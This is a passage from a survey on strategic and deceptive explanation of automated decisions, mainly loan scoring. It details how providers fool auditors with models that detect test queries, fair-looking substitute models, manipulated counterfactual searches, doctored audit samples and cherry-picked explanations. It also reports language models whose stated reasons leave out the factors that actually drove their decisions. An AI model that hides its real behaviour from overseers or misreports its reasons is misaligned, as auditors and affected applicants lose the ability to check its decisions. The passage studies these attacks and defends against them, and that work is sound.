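Courts rely on each side to reveal what the other would like to hide. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined this approach for facts that the parties can prove. If the decision-maker knows what facts to expect and what the parties want, competition between them may be unnecessary, because the decision-maker can infer enough from one party's silence. If the decision-maker is naive or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough. It helps most when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because an omission that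 suits one party then harms the other, who has a reason to supply the missing fact.

For that to work, the other party must have the missing fact. Kartik and colleagues point out that most research on competing informants, including Milgrom and Roberts's, assumes that all informed parties have the same information. The applicant lacks some of the lender's information. She can prove her income, years in the job and address, which the lender already knows, but she can't produce the formula. When she is deciding whether to contest the refusal, the lender is usually the only party telling her anything.

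The position improves if the dispute reaches a tribunal, where the lender and an ombudsman have opposed interests and the ombudsman may have the power to demand the formula. Access to the formula matters most here. A regulator hardly needs a rival to the lender unless it lacks the formula, in which case the rival must have it. Other lenders would gain from exposing a competitor but don't know its formula, and an investor who has already bought the loans may want the penalty kept secret.

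Opposed interests may also fail to help if disclosing or withholding evidence costs money. In 2015, for example, the American road safety regulator fined Honda 70 million dollars for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. Kartik and colleagues show that when withholding evidence costs money, each party discloses more if the other does. A party that withholds evidence hopes to make a better impression than it deserves, and the other party's evidence tends to correct that impression.

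The effect reverses if disclosure is what costs money. A party that stays silent to save money looks worse than it should, but it can rely on the other side's evidence to correct that impression. A decision-maker can then be worse off with two opposed informants than with one. For the district penalty, this suggests that fines for concealment and an ombudsman with independent evidence would reinforce each other. But if lenders stay silent mainly because analysing their models is expensive, a second source of information could lead them to disclose less.

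### Explanations chosen to change what applicants do

Computer scientists have modelled explanation as a strategy more directly, mostly with a lender and an applicant but no regulator. In *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020) study a lender that chooses which counterfactual explanation to give each applicant it refuses. The applicant makes the suggested change if the better chance of a loan is worth more to her than the effort. Of the changes she would be willing to make, the lender suggests the one that would make her most likely to repay.

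Suppose the applicant is willing either to earn 20,000 euros more or to stay in her job for four more years, and staying would be easier. If the extra income makes repayment more likely, the lender tells her about that option. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez acknowledge that this can look selfish. They answer that the harder change improves her finances more and is likely to leave her better off in the long run. That may be true of income, but she might still prefer to choose for herself.

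The lender can give only a limited number of different counterfactuals, a cap meant to balance transparency against trade secrets. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Repeatedly adding the most useful remaining counterfactual is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible result. If the lender chooses its decision rule and explanations together, the problem is still NP-hard, but it also has an approximate method with a guarantee.

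These results assume that the lender knows how burdensome each change would be for the applicant, and that a feature predicts repayment equally well after people change it. They also assume that the applicant doesn't know the decision rule or what other applicants were told. If she could compare letters with her neighbours, she might find an easier route to the loan, and the lender would lose its power to steer her. Lenders can defend this secrecy as protection against gaming, but *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) warns that this defence can also shield a decision-maker's own strategic behaviour.

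*Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (Harris, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2021) lets the lender recommend actions that may not help. The lender announces how it will choose its recommendations, then trains its model and advises each applicant privately. Applicants know the announced policy but not the model, and they follow the advice only if doing so is worthwhile on average.

Suppose, for example, that a loan is worth 2 to someone preparing an application, and paying off a debt would cost her 1. There is a 20% chance that paying it off would turn a refusal into an approval. Otherwise it would make no difference, because she would be approved or refused either way. The lender would like her to pay off the debt in every case.

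| What the lender reveals | How often she pays off the debt | Her average net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0 |
| The whole rule | 20% | 0.2 |
| The recommendation that suits the lender best | 40% | 0 |

With no information, she doesn't pay, because a 20% chance of gaining 2 is worth only 0.4, less than the cost of 1. If she knows the rule, she pays exactly when it helps. The lender does best by recommending payment whenever it would help and in a quarter of the cases where it wouldn't. A recommendation is then right half the time, so following it is worth 1 on average, which just covers the cost. The lender gets twice as many debts paid as under full disclosure, but half of those payments don't help the person who made them.

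Harris and colleagues write that neither side is ever worse off in expectation. In this example, the applicant is no worse off in expectation than if she heard nothing, but she would do better if she knew the whole rule. They prove that, for the lender, recommendations can beat both full disclosure and silence by almost as much as the payoffs allow. They also ran simulations based on 9,282 home-equity customers, with invented actions and costs. The best recommendations never did worse for the lender than either alternative, and their advantage grew as applicants became less certain about the model.

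The applicants in this model aren't deceived, because they know how often the advice is useless. A real lender is unlikely to publish that figure, and without it the same recommendations could easily mislead applicants. The model also depends on the advice being private. Harris and colleagues note that applicants who saw one another's recommendations might be able to work out the rule, and they leave public recommendations to later research.

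A provider doesn't always benefit from keeping its rule secret. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026), a simulation study of ride-hailing drivers, summarises earlier theory in which disclosure to strategic users often benefits the firm but not necessarily the users, and in which hiding a rule can backfire. This can happen partly because small errors in applicants' guesses about a rule can lead to large errors in its decisions, as Harris and colleagues also mention. A lender might therefore publish its formula out of self-interest, and applicants would not necessarily gain.

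Vo, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, ask which partial explanations can lead people to harm themselves. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that each further year in her job is worth "about 10 points", when it is really worth 5. She waits two years, expecting to reach 60, and scores 50. To rule out such mistakes for every possible cost of changing, an explanation must never overstate the benefit of a change that would really help. If g is the real score, f is the score according to the explanation, x₀ is the applicant's present situation and x is any situation with a higher real score, then

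f(x) − f(x₀) ≤ g(x) − g(x₀).

Vo and colleagues show that this condition is necessary and point out that LIME and SHAP are not designed to meet it. They recommend giving people a specific action and its true result, as counterfactual explanations do, such as "stay in your job for four more years and you will score 60". An applicant who takes the action only if the result is worth the effort and expense, and otherwise changes nothing, can't end up worse off. With a suitable recommendation, the lender can still bring about any response that wouldn't harm her.

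"Harm" here means ending up worse off than if she had changed nothing. By that standard the income letter is harmless, because earning 20,000 euros more would get her the loan, and she will try to earn it only if she thinks it's worth the effort. The model doesn't include contesting the refusal as an action, so not telling her about the district doesn't count as harm.

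## Attacks that hide a model's real behaviour from one audience

A lender can choose which true explanation to give without changing its model, but it can hide the district penalty more thoroughly by tampering with whatever one audience uses to check the model. An auditor might run an explanation program on the model, read a simplified version of its rules, or study a sample of past decisions. Since 2019, researchers have shown that a provider can corrupt each of these checks while still using the unfair model to decide applications.

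### Models that behave well only under test

LIME and SHAP both work by running a model on made-up people. LIME adds random noise to a real applicant's data and records how the output changes. SHAP replaces some of her data with other people's. Many of these made-up people look odd. If the lender's records store district A as 1 and every other district as 0, the noise can produce an applicant whose district is 0.37, and swapping can produce a 20-year-old with 25 years in the job.

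A provider can exploit this oddness, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019). They combined a biased model f, a harmless model ψ and a detector that guesses whether a case is real:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real case, and ψ(x) otherwise.

Real people get the biased model's decisions, but the explanation program's queries mostly go to the harmless model, so the program describes that one. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar deception of regulators by Volkswagen, whose cars detected test conditions and temporarily complied with the emissions rules.

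In the 2019 experiments, the biased models decided by race alone or, for the German Credit data, by gender alone. The harmless models used made-up facts unrelated to race or, for German Credit, the loan rate as a percentage of income. The table shows how well the disguise worked with a single decoy fact.

| Data | Cases where LIME no longer ranked race or gender first | The same for SHAP | Decisions that the SHAP disguise left unchanged |
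|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (Florida arrests) | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

Models disguised to fool LIME made exactly the same decisions as the biased models. Disguising them from SHAP changed between 9% and 25% of decisions, because the detector sometimes misclassified real people as artificial cases. SHAP was also harder to fool with two decoys, which displaced race as the top-ranked feature in only 67% of the COMPAS cases and 71% of the Communities and Crime cases.

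The disguise depends on a detector that can tell real cases from artificial ones. When the detector could not do this, LIME and SHAP both correctly ranked race first. A disguise built for LIME also failed against SHAP, and one built for SHAP worked only sometimes against LIME, so a provider does best if it knows which program the auditor will use.

### A fair-looking substitute

A provider can also leave its model untouched and show the auditor a different one. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) presents a program that finds such substitutes. It searches for short lists of if-then rules that mostly agree with the real model's decisions but treat two groups more equally, and the provider chooses how much agreement to trade for fairness. The invented 80-point rule in the loan case, which ignores districts, is a substitute of this kind.

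In the first of two situations the researchers imagined, a group of people complain together and the provider has to give one explanation that fits them all. They measured unfairness as the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions.

| Data | Gap in the real model | Gap in the substitute | Agreement between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income (1994 American census) | 13 points | 5.8 points | 91% |
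| ProPublica (reoffending in Florida) | 17 points | 8 points | 75% |

A separate auditing program ranked gender as the second most important fact in the real census model and the least important in the substitute. On the Florida data, race fell from fifth to thirteenth. But the Florida substitute gave the wrong outcome for a quarter of the people it was supposed to cover, and some of them would surely notice that the rule in their letter did not lead to the decision they received.

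In the second situation, each person complains alone, and the provider can make a separate substitute for each of them. The researchers tried this for 2,634 women in the census data and 285 Black defendants in Florida. With the strongest emphasis on fairness, they found a substitute for every person that matched the real decision. Each woman's substitute showed no gender gap among the people most like her. The provider can therefore deceive people one at a time without losing any agreement with its real decisions, whereas deceiving a group loses some.

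The group's complaint is a weaker safeguard than the Florida figure suggests. In a follow-up paper, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues found that substitutes can also fit people they were not built for, and that a substitute made for one model can work for another. They concluded that fairwashing would be difficult to detect in practice. Goethals and colleagues point out that a successful fairwash removes the decision subject's chance to contest a decision made on unfair grounds.

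### What one person can check, and what a group can

Le Merrer and Trédan proved that one decision and one explanation can't reveal that the explanation's rule was invented. An applicant who questions a remote model can check that the explanation gets her own facts right and leads to the decision she received, but not whether it would also lead to the decisions other applicants received.

Suppose a lender may use only two facts, whether an applicant's income is high or low and whether they have been in their job for a long or short time. This gives four kinds of applicant. A rule must approve or refuse each kind, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. Exactly half of them refuse any given kind, because each rule that refuses it has an opposite that approves it. A lender that really used the applicant's district could therefore explain a refusal with any of eight rules that use only the two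 permitted facts. The proportion stays at half however many facts the lender may use.

The applicant can narrow down the lender's rule by comparing decisions with other applicants. If she compares hers with that of someone of a different kind, only four of the sixteen possible rules fit both. Adding a decision from a third kind of applicant leaves two rules, and adding one from the fourth leaves one. Better still, she may find someone of her own kind who got the opposite decision, which makes the two decisions an incoherent pair. Such a pair always exists if the lender used a forbidden fact.

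Twenty yes-or-no facts can combine in more than a million ways, so even a large group would leave most combinations unchecked. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg found much the same for pooled letters.

One person could instead send the model many versions of an application. Le Merrer and Trédan tried this in 2019 with 30 small neural networks trained on the German Credit data. They took real profiles and replaced four sensitive facts (employment, sex and marital status, age, and whether the person was a foreigner) with those of other real people. The decision changed 4.25% of the time when they replaced all four, and 0.27% of the time when they replaced only sex and marital status.

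They estimated that a person would need 160 pairs to be 99% confident of catching a discriminating model by the first method and 2,555 by the second. The average rates alone imply fewer, about 106 and 1,700. Either way, the person would have to submit many loan applications, and the provider can block anyone who sends too many. A search that finds no incriminating pair doesn't prove that the provider is honest.

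### Counterfactuals that depend on where the search starts

Programs that look for counterfactual explanations often start with the applicant's real facts and adjust them step by step, choosing each step to move closer to approval while changing the facts as little as possible. They stop when no small step improves the result, so they may miss a different, smaller change that would also lead to approval.

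Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained neural networks to exploit the way a counterfactual search depends on its starting point. If the search starts from people's real records, it ends at a distant counterfactual for both of two groups, so an auditor who compares them finds that both would have to change by about the same amount. But training also gives the provider a small adjustment to make to those records. If staff apply it to the records of people they favour before starting the search, the program finds a much easier route to approval. In one illustration, the adjustment changed a man's age by half a year.

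The tests covered four programs and two datasets. On Communities and Crime, where a favourable prediction means a low risk of violent crime, the changes suggested by one widely used program had an average size of 35.7 for mostly Black communities and 35.3 for the others. After the adjustment, the second figure fell to 1.8, about a twentieth of its original value. With the other three programs, it fell by a factor of between 2.3 and 4.5. On German Credit, which had far fewer adjustable facts, the reductions were only about twofold. The manipulated networks were nearly as accurate as an ordinary one, so their error rates would not reveal the manipulation.

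Each of these counterfactuals can be true, in that the suggested change would reverse the decision, and still mislead by implying that a much smaller change would not. A woman who is told she needs 20,000 euros more may be able to get the loan with 2,000 more, while a man in her position may be told that 2,000 is enough.

This trick could not work on the lender's formula, which only adds up points and so has no separate local minima where a search could get stuck. Slack and colleagues needed the flexibility of neural networks, and they left open whether a provider could manipulate decision trees or rule lists in the same way.

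### Samples and scores altered before an audit

Auditors often work from data that the provider supplies, so the provider can also hide bias by choosing which records to hand over. American regulators commonly divide the lower of two groups' approval rates by the higher one and become concerned if the result is below 0.8. Suppose the lender approves 30% of applicants from district A and 60% of the others, a ratio of 0.5. Random samples of 100 files from each group would contain about 30 and 60 approvals. But the lender could select genuine files so that the samples contain 42 and 52 approvals, a ratio of 0.81.

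Lafargue and colleagues tested how far a provider could take this before a supervisor noticed. In their set-up, the auditor sees only the sample, but a supervisor can compare it with the full data using seven statistical tests. The table gives the highest ratios they achieved without failing any test, using samples of 10% and 20% of the data. Some of their methods selected records and others altered them.

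| Data | Real ratio | Highest undetected ratio, 10% sample | Highest undetected ratio, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Adult Income | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |

On three of the seven datasets, an unfair model could pass the 0.8 threshold unnoticed. Two of the three were already fairly close to the threshold. The third, the fraud data, was not, but only about 1% of its cases had the outcome in question, so altering a handful of records was enough. On the other four datasets, the supervisor's tests left the provider little or no room to reach the threshold. These results are the provider's best out of many attempts, and they assume that it knows which tests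 the supervisor will use. The limits apply only if a supervisor compares the sample with the full data.

A cruder method keeps the scores unchanged but reassigns them to different people. *The Unseen Hand* (Khan and Khan, 2026) describes an attacker who controls a model's outputs and makes many small swaps of scores between people in the advantaged and disadvantaged groups before the auditor sees the list. In one setting, using records of 520 Bangladeshi diabetes patients, the ratio between the sexes' rates of positive predictions went from 2.40 to 0.99, where a ratio of 1 means equal rates. SHAP's attribution to gender fell to practically zero.

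Khan and Khan's own figures show that the attack sometimes moved fairness measures away from their ideal values, although they report consistent movement towards them. In the same diabetes setting, a measure that compares error rates moved away from its ideal value of 0, from 0.03 to −0.26. On German Credit, the ratio started at 0.90, and three of the six settings moved it further from 1.

Such swaps are also easy to expose if the auditor talks to the people the decisions were about. If the refused applicant's letter gives her score as 40 and the auditor's file gives it as 65, somebody has altered the file.

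### Cherry-picking and why it is hard to detect

A provider can hide a model's real behaviour without tampering with anything, by generating many explanations and keeping the one it likes. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines when this counts as cherry-picking. The models and explanation methods the provider considers produce a set of candidate explanations, and the provider has a rule for ranking them, including a way to break ties. An explanation is cherry-picked if the rule ranks another candidate above it.

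In one example, a lender refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman with a temporary contract and an income of 25,000 euros. The lender's program finds five counterfactuals.

| What would have got her the loan | Facts changed | Distance from her real facts |
|---|---|---|
| 28,000 euros, male | 2 | 1.044 |
| 30,000 euros, permanent contract, aged 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| 26,000 euros, permanent contract, aged 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
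| 35,000 euros, male, aged 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| 30,000 euros, male, permanent contract, aged 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

The lender's real rule is to change as few facts as possible, so it should report the first explanation, which reveals that her gender counted. Reporting the third instead would be cherry-picking. But the lender can look at the table first and then announce that it ranks explanations by distance, a respectable criterion that many programs use. The third explanation now ranks first, by a margin of 0.019, and the auditor sees a lender that followed its stated rule. Hinns and colleagues call this *omittance*, because the lender leaves out the rule it really used.

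Whether an auditor can detect cherry-picking depends on which of three levels of access the auditor has. With *full procedural access*, the auditor has the code, the models, the ranking rule and the random seeds, which are the numbers that fix a program's random choices. With *partial procedural access*, the auditor lacks at least one of these, such as the seeds or the model. With *explanation-only access*, the auditor has only the explanations, as a group of applicants would if they pooled their letters.

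The test of full access used census data and ran the counterfactual program DiCE ten times for each person. The imaginary provider secretly avoided explanations that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. When it claimed to rank explanations by distance, an audit of ten people exposed the practice. When it claimed to rank them by the number of facts changed, auditing the same ten people revealed nothing, because so many candidate explanations tied. An audit of 100 people then exposed eight cases. If eight in 100 is typical, a random audit of ten people would miss the practice about 43% of the time, and an audit of 50 less than 2% of the time. This kind of detection therefore needs larger audits and a ranking rule that produces few ties.

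Restrictions like this are much harder to detect with only partial access. The researchers varied the seeds in 100 pairs of runs, each covering 500 people. In each pair, one run could change any fact and the other could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run's explanations looked better, changing fewer facts on average, even though it had fewer options. This version of DiCE stops at the first change that works, so barring some facts can lead it to a shorter answer. An auditor who doesn't know the seeds therefore can't tell from the quality of the explanations whether somebody restricted them.

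Detecting these attacks from the explanations alone is practically impossible, because some combination of model and explanation method could have produced almost any explanation. The one useful exception is when the explanations conflict with what is claimed about the model. Suppose a lender claims to use a simple points formula but tells a refused woman that she should have earned more and an otherwise identical refused man that he should have earned less. No formula that adds up points can produce both answers, so the lender is hiding something about its model or its explanations.

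An auditor with full access who reruns the stated procedure and gets the same explanation learns only that the procedure can produce it. The provider may have tried a hundred other procedures before choosing that one, and the auditor could not detect this by taking a larger sample.

### What each defence stops

| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries that resemble real people | Models that behave well only on artificial cases | Substitute models, cherry-picking |
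| Method, seeds and ranking fixed in advance | Choosing a rule after seeing the options | Rules that omit a fact by design, models trained to fool the method |
| Direct tests of the model | Substitute models, invented rules | A different model for the auditor |
| Large samples that the auditor draws | Most selected or altered samples | Small improvements, false records |
| Cryptographic commitment and proof | Swapped models, invented rules, altered settings | Models trained to give harmless explanations |

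The first defence against the 2019 attack is to use realistic queries, because the disguised model gives its biased answer when it can't detect that a query is artificial. In the loan case, an auditor could change only a real applicant's district, since the resulting person might well exist. This is harder when a file contains dozens of related facts, because changing just one may create an implausible person. The AXE measure avoids the problem by comparing only real people. *SHLIME* (2025) is another attempt to protect LIME and SHAP against this attack.

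Slack and colleagues also tried to protect counterfactual searches by adding random noise to the starting point. On Communities and Crime, this cut the favoured group's advantage from about 20 times to 1.2 times, but the manipulated model's accuracy also fell to 75%. Limiting how many facts the search could change also helped, as did using a smaller model, though the smaller model was only 72% accurate instead of 80%.

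Hinns and colleagues mainly recommend fixing the procedure in advance. Providers would disclose their settings and computing budgets, a policy would determine the seeds, and industries such as banking would agree on standard methods and rankings. A lender that disliked the answer could then no longer switch from counting changes to measuring distance.

But a rule can hide the district without any cherry-picking. All three counterfactuals in the original loan case change a single fact, so a rule that prefers few changes produces a three-way tie. The lender might announce well in advance a considerate-sounding policy of breaking ties in favour of things people can reasonably be asked to change. Every refused applicant from district A would then hear about income or years in the job rather than the district. To prevent this, a standard would have to require lenders to report sensitive facts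 separately.

Announcing the explanation method also helps a provider that is willing to train its model to defeat that method. The 2021 attack assumes that the provider knows which counterfactual program the auditor will run. Slack and colleagues consider this realistic because agencies often publish their tests. One solution would be to publicly specify the method the provider must use while the auditor keeps its own method private.

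An auditor who can run the real model may not need explanations at all, as Bordt and colleagues argued. With the lender's formula, the auditor could change the recorded district of each refused applicant from district A and count how many refusals become approvals. A fairwashed substitute can't mislead the auditor here, because the test doesn't use it.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, go further and call post-hoc methods "structurally incapable" of certifying that a model treats groups alike in its reasoning. They argue that equal treatment depends on what would happen if someone's group changed, which observed data can't establish without assumptions about causes. Direct tests fill part of this gap by showing what the model does when only the district changes, but they don't show whether living in district A had already lowered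 the applicant's income.

Direct tests also depend on the auditor getting the same model as everybody else. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways a provider can violate this condition: deciding with one model and explaining with another, swapping models for particular people, or changing the model after the audit. Auditors can catch some of this by running the model on people who have already received decisions and comparing the results with their letters.

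The main remedy for selected samples is to keep the provider from choosing them. Lafargue and colleagues recommend this, and also advise auditors to ask for larger samples and combine several statistical tests. On all seven datasets, doubling the sample reduced the largest improvement that went undetected. But if the provider has falsified its complete records, a representative sample of them will also be false.

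### Proving that an explanation came from the real model

Le Merrer and Trédan suggested in 2019 that cryptography might help where questioning fails. ExpProof puts this idea into practice for LIME. It lets a lender prove that it explained the model it really used, without revealing that model. The procedure has four steps:

1. Before it receives any applications, the lender publishes a *commitment*, a short string computed from the numbers inside its model. The string reveals nothing about those numbers, but the lender can't later pass off a different model as the one it committed to. It can commit to the settings of its explanation program in the same way.
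2. The applicant sends her data and a random number. The lender adds a secret random number that it committed to earlier, and the sum determines which artificial cases LIME will use. Neither side can steer the choice.
3. The lender returns a decision, an explanation and a *zero-knowledge proof*, a piece of data which shows that the explanation follows from the committed model but gives away nothing else about it.
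4. The applicant's computer checks the proof.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three standard datasets, two of them about credit. For neural networks, producing a proof took at most about a minute and a half on a large server, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. A variant that looks for the nearest opposite decision before explaining took almost five minutes. The networks had only two layers of 16 units each, so these times are a poor guide to how long a large model would take. But many lenders use small models, and a lender can easily wait a few minutes before sending a refusal.

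Commitments would also help keep explanations consistent across audiences. If the applicant, the regulator and the investor all hold the same string, each can confirm that their explanation came from the same model, even if they never meet. The lender could no longer use the 80-point rule to explain the refusal to the applicant while showing the regulator the real formula.

The proof shows only that the lender ran the agreed method correctly on the committed model. A disguised model of the 2019 kind is still a single model, so a lender could commit to it, run LIME honestly and send a valid proof of a harmless-looking explanation. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that ExpProof can't prevent this manipulation. That would also require a proof of how the lender trained the model, which other researchers have studied but ExpProof does not include.

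A valid proof also does not guarantee that an explanation is complete, because LIME reports only as many factors as its settings allow. A lender that had committed to reporting one factor could send the applicant a verified explanation that names her income and leaves out her address.

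## Explanations written by language models for different listeners

Even an attribution with a cryptographic proof is only a list of numbers, and a refused applicant needs a letter. A lender can pass the attributions to a language model, which turns them into prose for whichever audience the lender names. Anyone who holds the attributions can check the letter against them. Language models can also make decisions themselves and give reasons for them, but there is no such record to check those reasons against, so researchers have to change the model's inputs and see what happens to the decision.

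### Turning attributions into a letter

Errors can enter an explanation before the language model starts writing. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, trained a credit model on public loan data and averaged its SHAP and LIME attributions. The two methods mostly picked the same top ten factors but ranked them differently. The language model then received only the four strongest factors for each applicant, which covered an average of 72% of the total attribution.

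The written explanation added worse errors. One applicant earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow the same amount. According to the attributions, the size of the loan was by far the main reason for the predicted default risk of 94%, but the text didn't mention it. The text instead attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and plan to fund a venture, all of which had lowered the prediction. Pratama and Tseng audited only this text, and they used Phi-2, a very small language model, so the case doesn't show how often such errors happen.

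A letter can match the attributions and still mislead. In their credit model, past defaults hardly appeared in the attributions because the model relied on a loan grade that already took them into account. A letter based on these attributions would leave out the defaults even though they had affected the outcome.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) measured error rates for larger models. It used 100 people with unfavourable decisions from each of four datasets, covering credit, promotion, remedial classes and law school admission. Five language models wrote a letter to each person from the three strongest SHAP factors. The table shows how often the letters gave the right values, the right directions (whether a factor helped or hurt) and the right order of importance.

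| Language model | Values | Directions | Order | Directions, German Credit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 92.7% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 60.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 67.8% |

In 86% of the direction errors, the letter cited a factor that had helped the person as a reason for the bad outcome. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. In the German Credit data, for example, having a "critical" credit history counted in an applicant's favour. This is counterintuitive, and GPT-4o mini never described it correctly. An applicant who received such a letter might try to change something that was helping her.

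These errors unintentionally affected some groups more than others. In the promotion data, one to five years of work experience always helped, but GPT-4o mini described it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had that much experience, so the letters correctly stated whether the most important factor helped or hurt for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Younger employees had the same problem. Changing only their recorded age made almost no difference, so the errors came from their job histories rather than the age label.

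An explanation can also agree with a model's decision but give different reasons from the model's. In *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026), which covered only 14 cases, standalone language-model explanations agreed with the direction of the predicted risk 93% of the time, but their average match with the predictor's main SHAP factors was only 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. By contrast, *NEURON* (2026) reports that its clinical narratives covered 94% of the total SHAP weight and named nearly the same factors in 30 runs.

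Checking the text after the model has written it removes many errors. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) had one program extract each claim from a narrative and compare it with the SHAP table, then sent any mismatches back to the model that wrote the narrative. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, three rounds reduced the number of unfaithful narratives by 90%.

### One record, several audiences

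Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are You Explaining To?*, tested whether explanations written for different audiences stay true to the same attributions. Their system, XstrAI, takes predictions of diabetes and stroke risk made by separate models and gives the same fixed record of each prediction to three separate teams of language-model agents. Each team plans, writes and reviews an explanation for one audience. Another language model then extracted the claims from each explanation for comparison with the record.

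| Version for | Values that match | Directions that match | Order that matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Data scientists | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Patients | 0% | 70% | 79% |

By design, the patients' versions contained no measurements and listed the factors in a different order. Factors that patients could do something about, such as weight, moved up by an average of 0.62 places, and the others moved down by 0.31. A lender with the same policy would place income and years in the job higher in the applicant's letter and her district lower.

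The 70% is harder to defend. Some of the mismatches may come from wording too vague for the extractor to read, but others were real reversals, at least in drafts. The system's reviewer caught one draft for a patient that listed hypertension and gender among the reasons for a high stroke risk, although both had lowered the prediction. Simplifying the text does not seem to require such errors, because a single prompt that only named patients as the audience kept 99% of the directions. Yet three other language models ranked XstrAI's texts for patients first, so they were evidently judging something other than accuracy.

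Musicco and colleagues compared each version with the record but not with the other versions. But if the clinicians' version matches every direction in the record and the patients' version matches only 70%, the two must differ on roughly 30% of directions. A clinician and a patient who compared their versions could find the same factor described as raising the risk in one and lowering it in the other.

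*PONTE* (Vineis, Silvestri and colleagues, 2026) includes a loan applicant and a bank officer among its audiences. Its system adjusts how technical, long, deep and practical a text is, then checks that the numbers are right and that the text mentions every change a counterfactual requires. On credit data, single drafts without these checks got the numbers right at least 96% of the time, but 9% to 12% left out a required change. An applicant who is told about only one of two necessary changes could make it and still not get the loan. With checks and rewriting, 2% of the texts were incomplete.

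However, the check covers only the counterfactual the lender supplies. A letter about earning 20,000 euros more would pass even if it didn't mention the district. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) proposes linking every audience's version to shared evidence, with a note of what each version simplifies. If a claim changes, someone has to review every version it affects. This would help keep the versions consistent, as long as the shared evidence includes the district.

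### Testing a model's account of its own decision

Suppose a language model refuses a loan application and gives low income as the reason. A researcher can submit the application again with only the address changed. If the model now approves the loan, the address affected the decision, and the explanation was not faithful because it left the address out. The researcher has to repeat the test, because a model's answers can vary by chance. If the decision stays the same, the test shows only that the address made no difference in this case.

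Many studies instead plant a hint, such as "I think the answer is B", in a multiple-choice question. They pick out the cases in which the model switches to B and count how many of the explanations mention the hint.

This work goes back to 2023. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) reports that Miles Turpin and colleagues found that models often justified stereotype-based answers without mentioning the stereotyped feature. Other early studies found that the faithfulness of explanations varied by task and often declined in larger models. The models in those studies are now long out of date.

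In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In one task, the models chose a financial adviser for each of 100 invented clients, using 18 facts about the client, and named the three facts that had most influenced the choice. In the other task, they rated the risk of 100 prompts and named the three main risks. The researchers measured each factor's influence by changing it alone to see whether the output changed and, separately, by keeping it while hiding the other factors to see whether the output stayed the same.

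| Average over eight model settings | Choosing an adviser | Rating a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the stated order with the effect of changing a factor | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Correlation of the stated order with the effect of keeping only that factor | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Answers that left out a factor stronger than one they named, when changed | 58% | 26% |
| The same, when kept alone | 58% | 9% |

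A correlation of 1 would mean that the models always ranked their three factors correctly, and 0 that their order was no better than chance. Part of the difference in omissions comes from the design of the tasks. With 18 facts about a client, any of the 15 that a model didn't name could matter more than the weakest of the three it did. The prompts contained only three or four risks, so there was usually at most one to leave out.

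Reasoning more before answering helped GPT-5.4 name the right factors. When the researchers measured strength by keeping one factor in the adviser task, the share of its answers that left out a stronger factor fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% at the highest reasoning setting. Its ranking of the factors it named did not improve as steadily. A newer model does not always give better reasons. On the same measure, Claude Sonnet 5 left out a stronger factor 76% of the time, compared with 52% for the older Claude Opus 4.6.

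Results from tests with planted hints depend heavily on the judge of the explanations. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a test of reasoning models, one automatic judge rated 69.7% of explanations faithful and another 82.6%. For hints that conveyed the user's opinion, the two judges differed by 43 percentage points. These hints matter most for explanations to different listeners, so any single figure for them warrants caution.

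The same study found that models did not mention the hint equally often in their final answers and in the reasoning they wrote beforehand. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this gap in models that anyone can download. Because of the gap, two audiences could learn different reasons for the same decision even if nobody wrote them separate explanations. An applicant normally sees only the final answer, while an auditor with access to the lender's logs might also see the reasoning.

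### When the listener has an opinion

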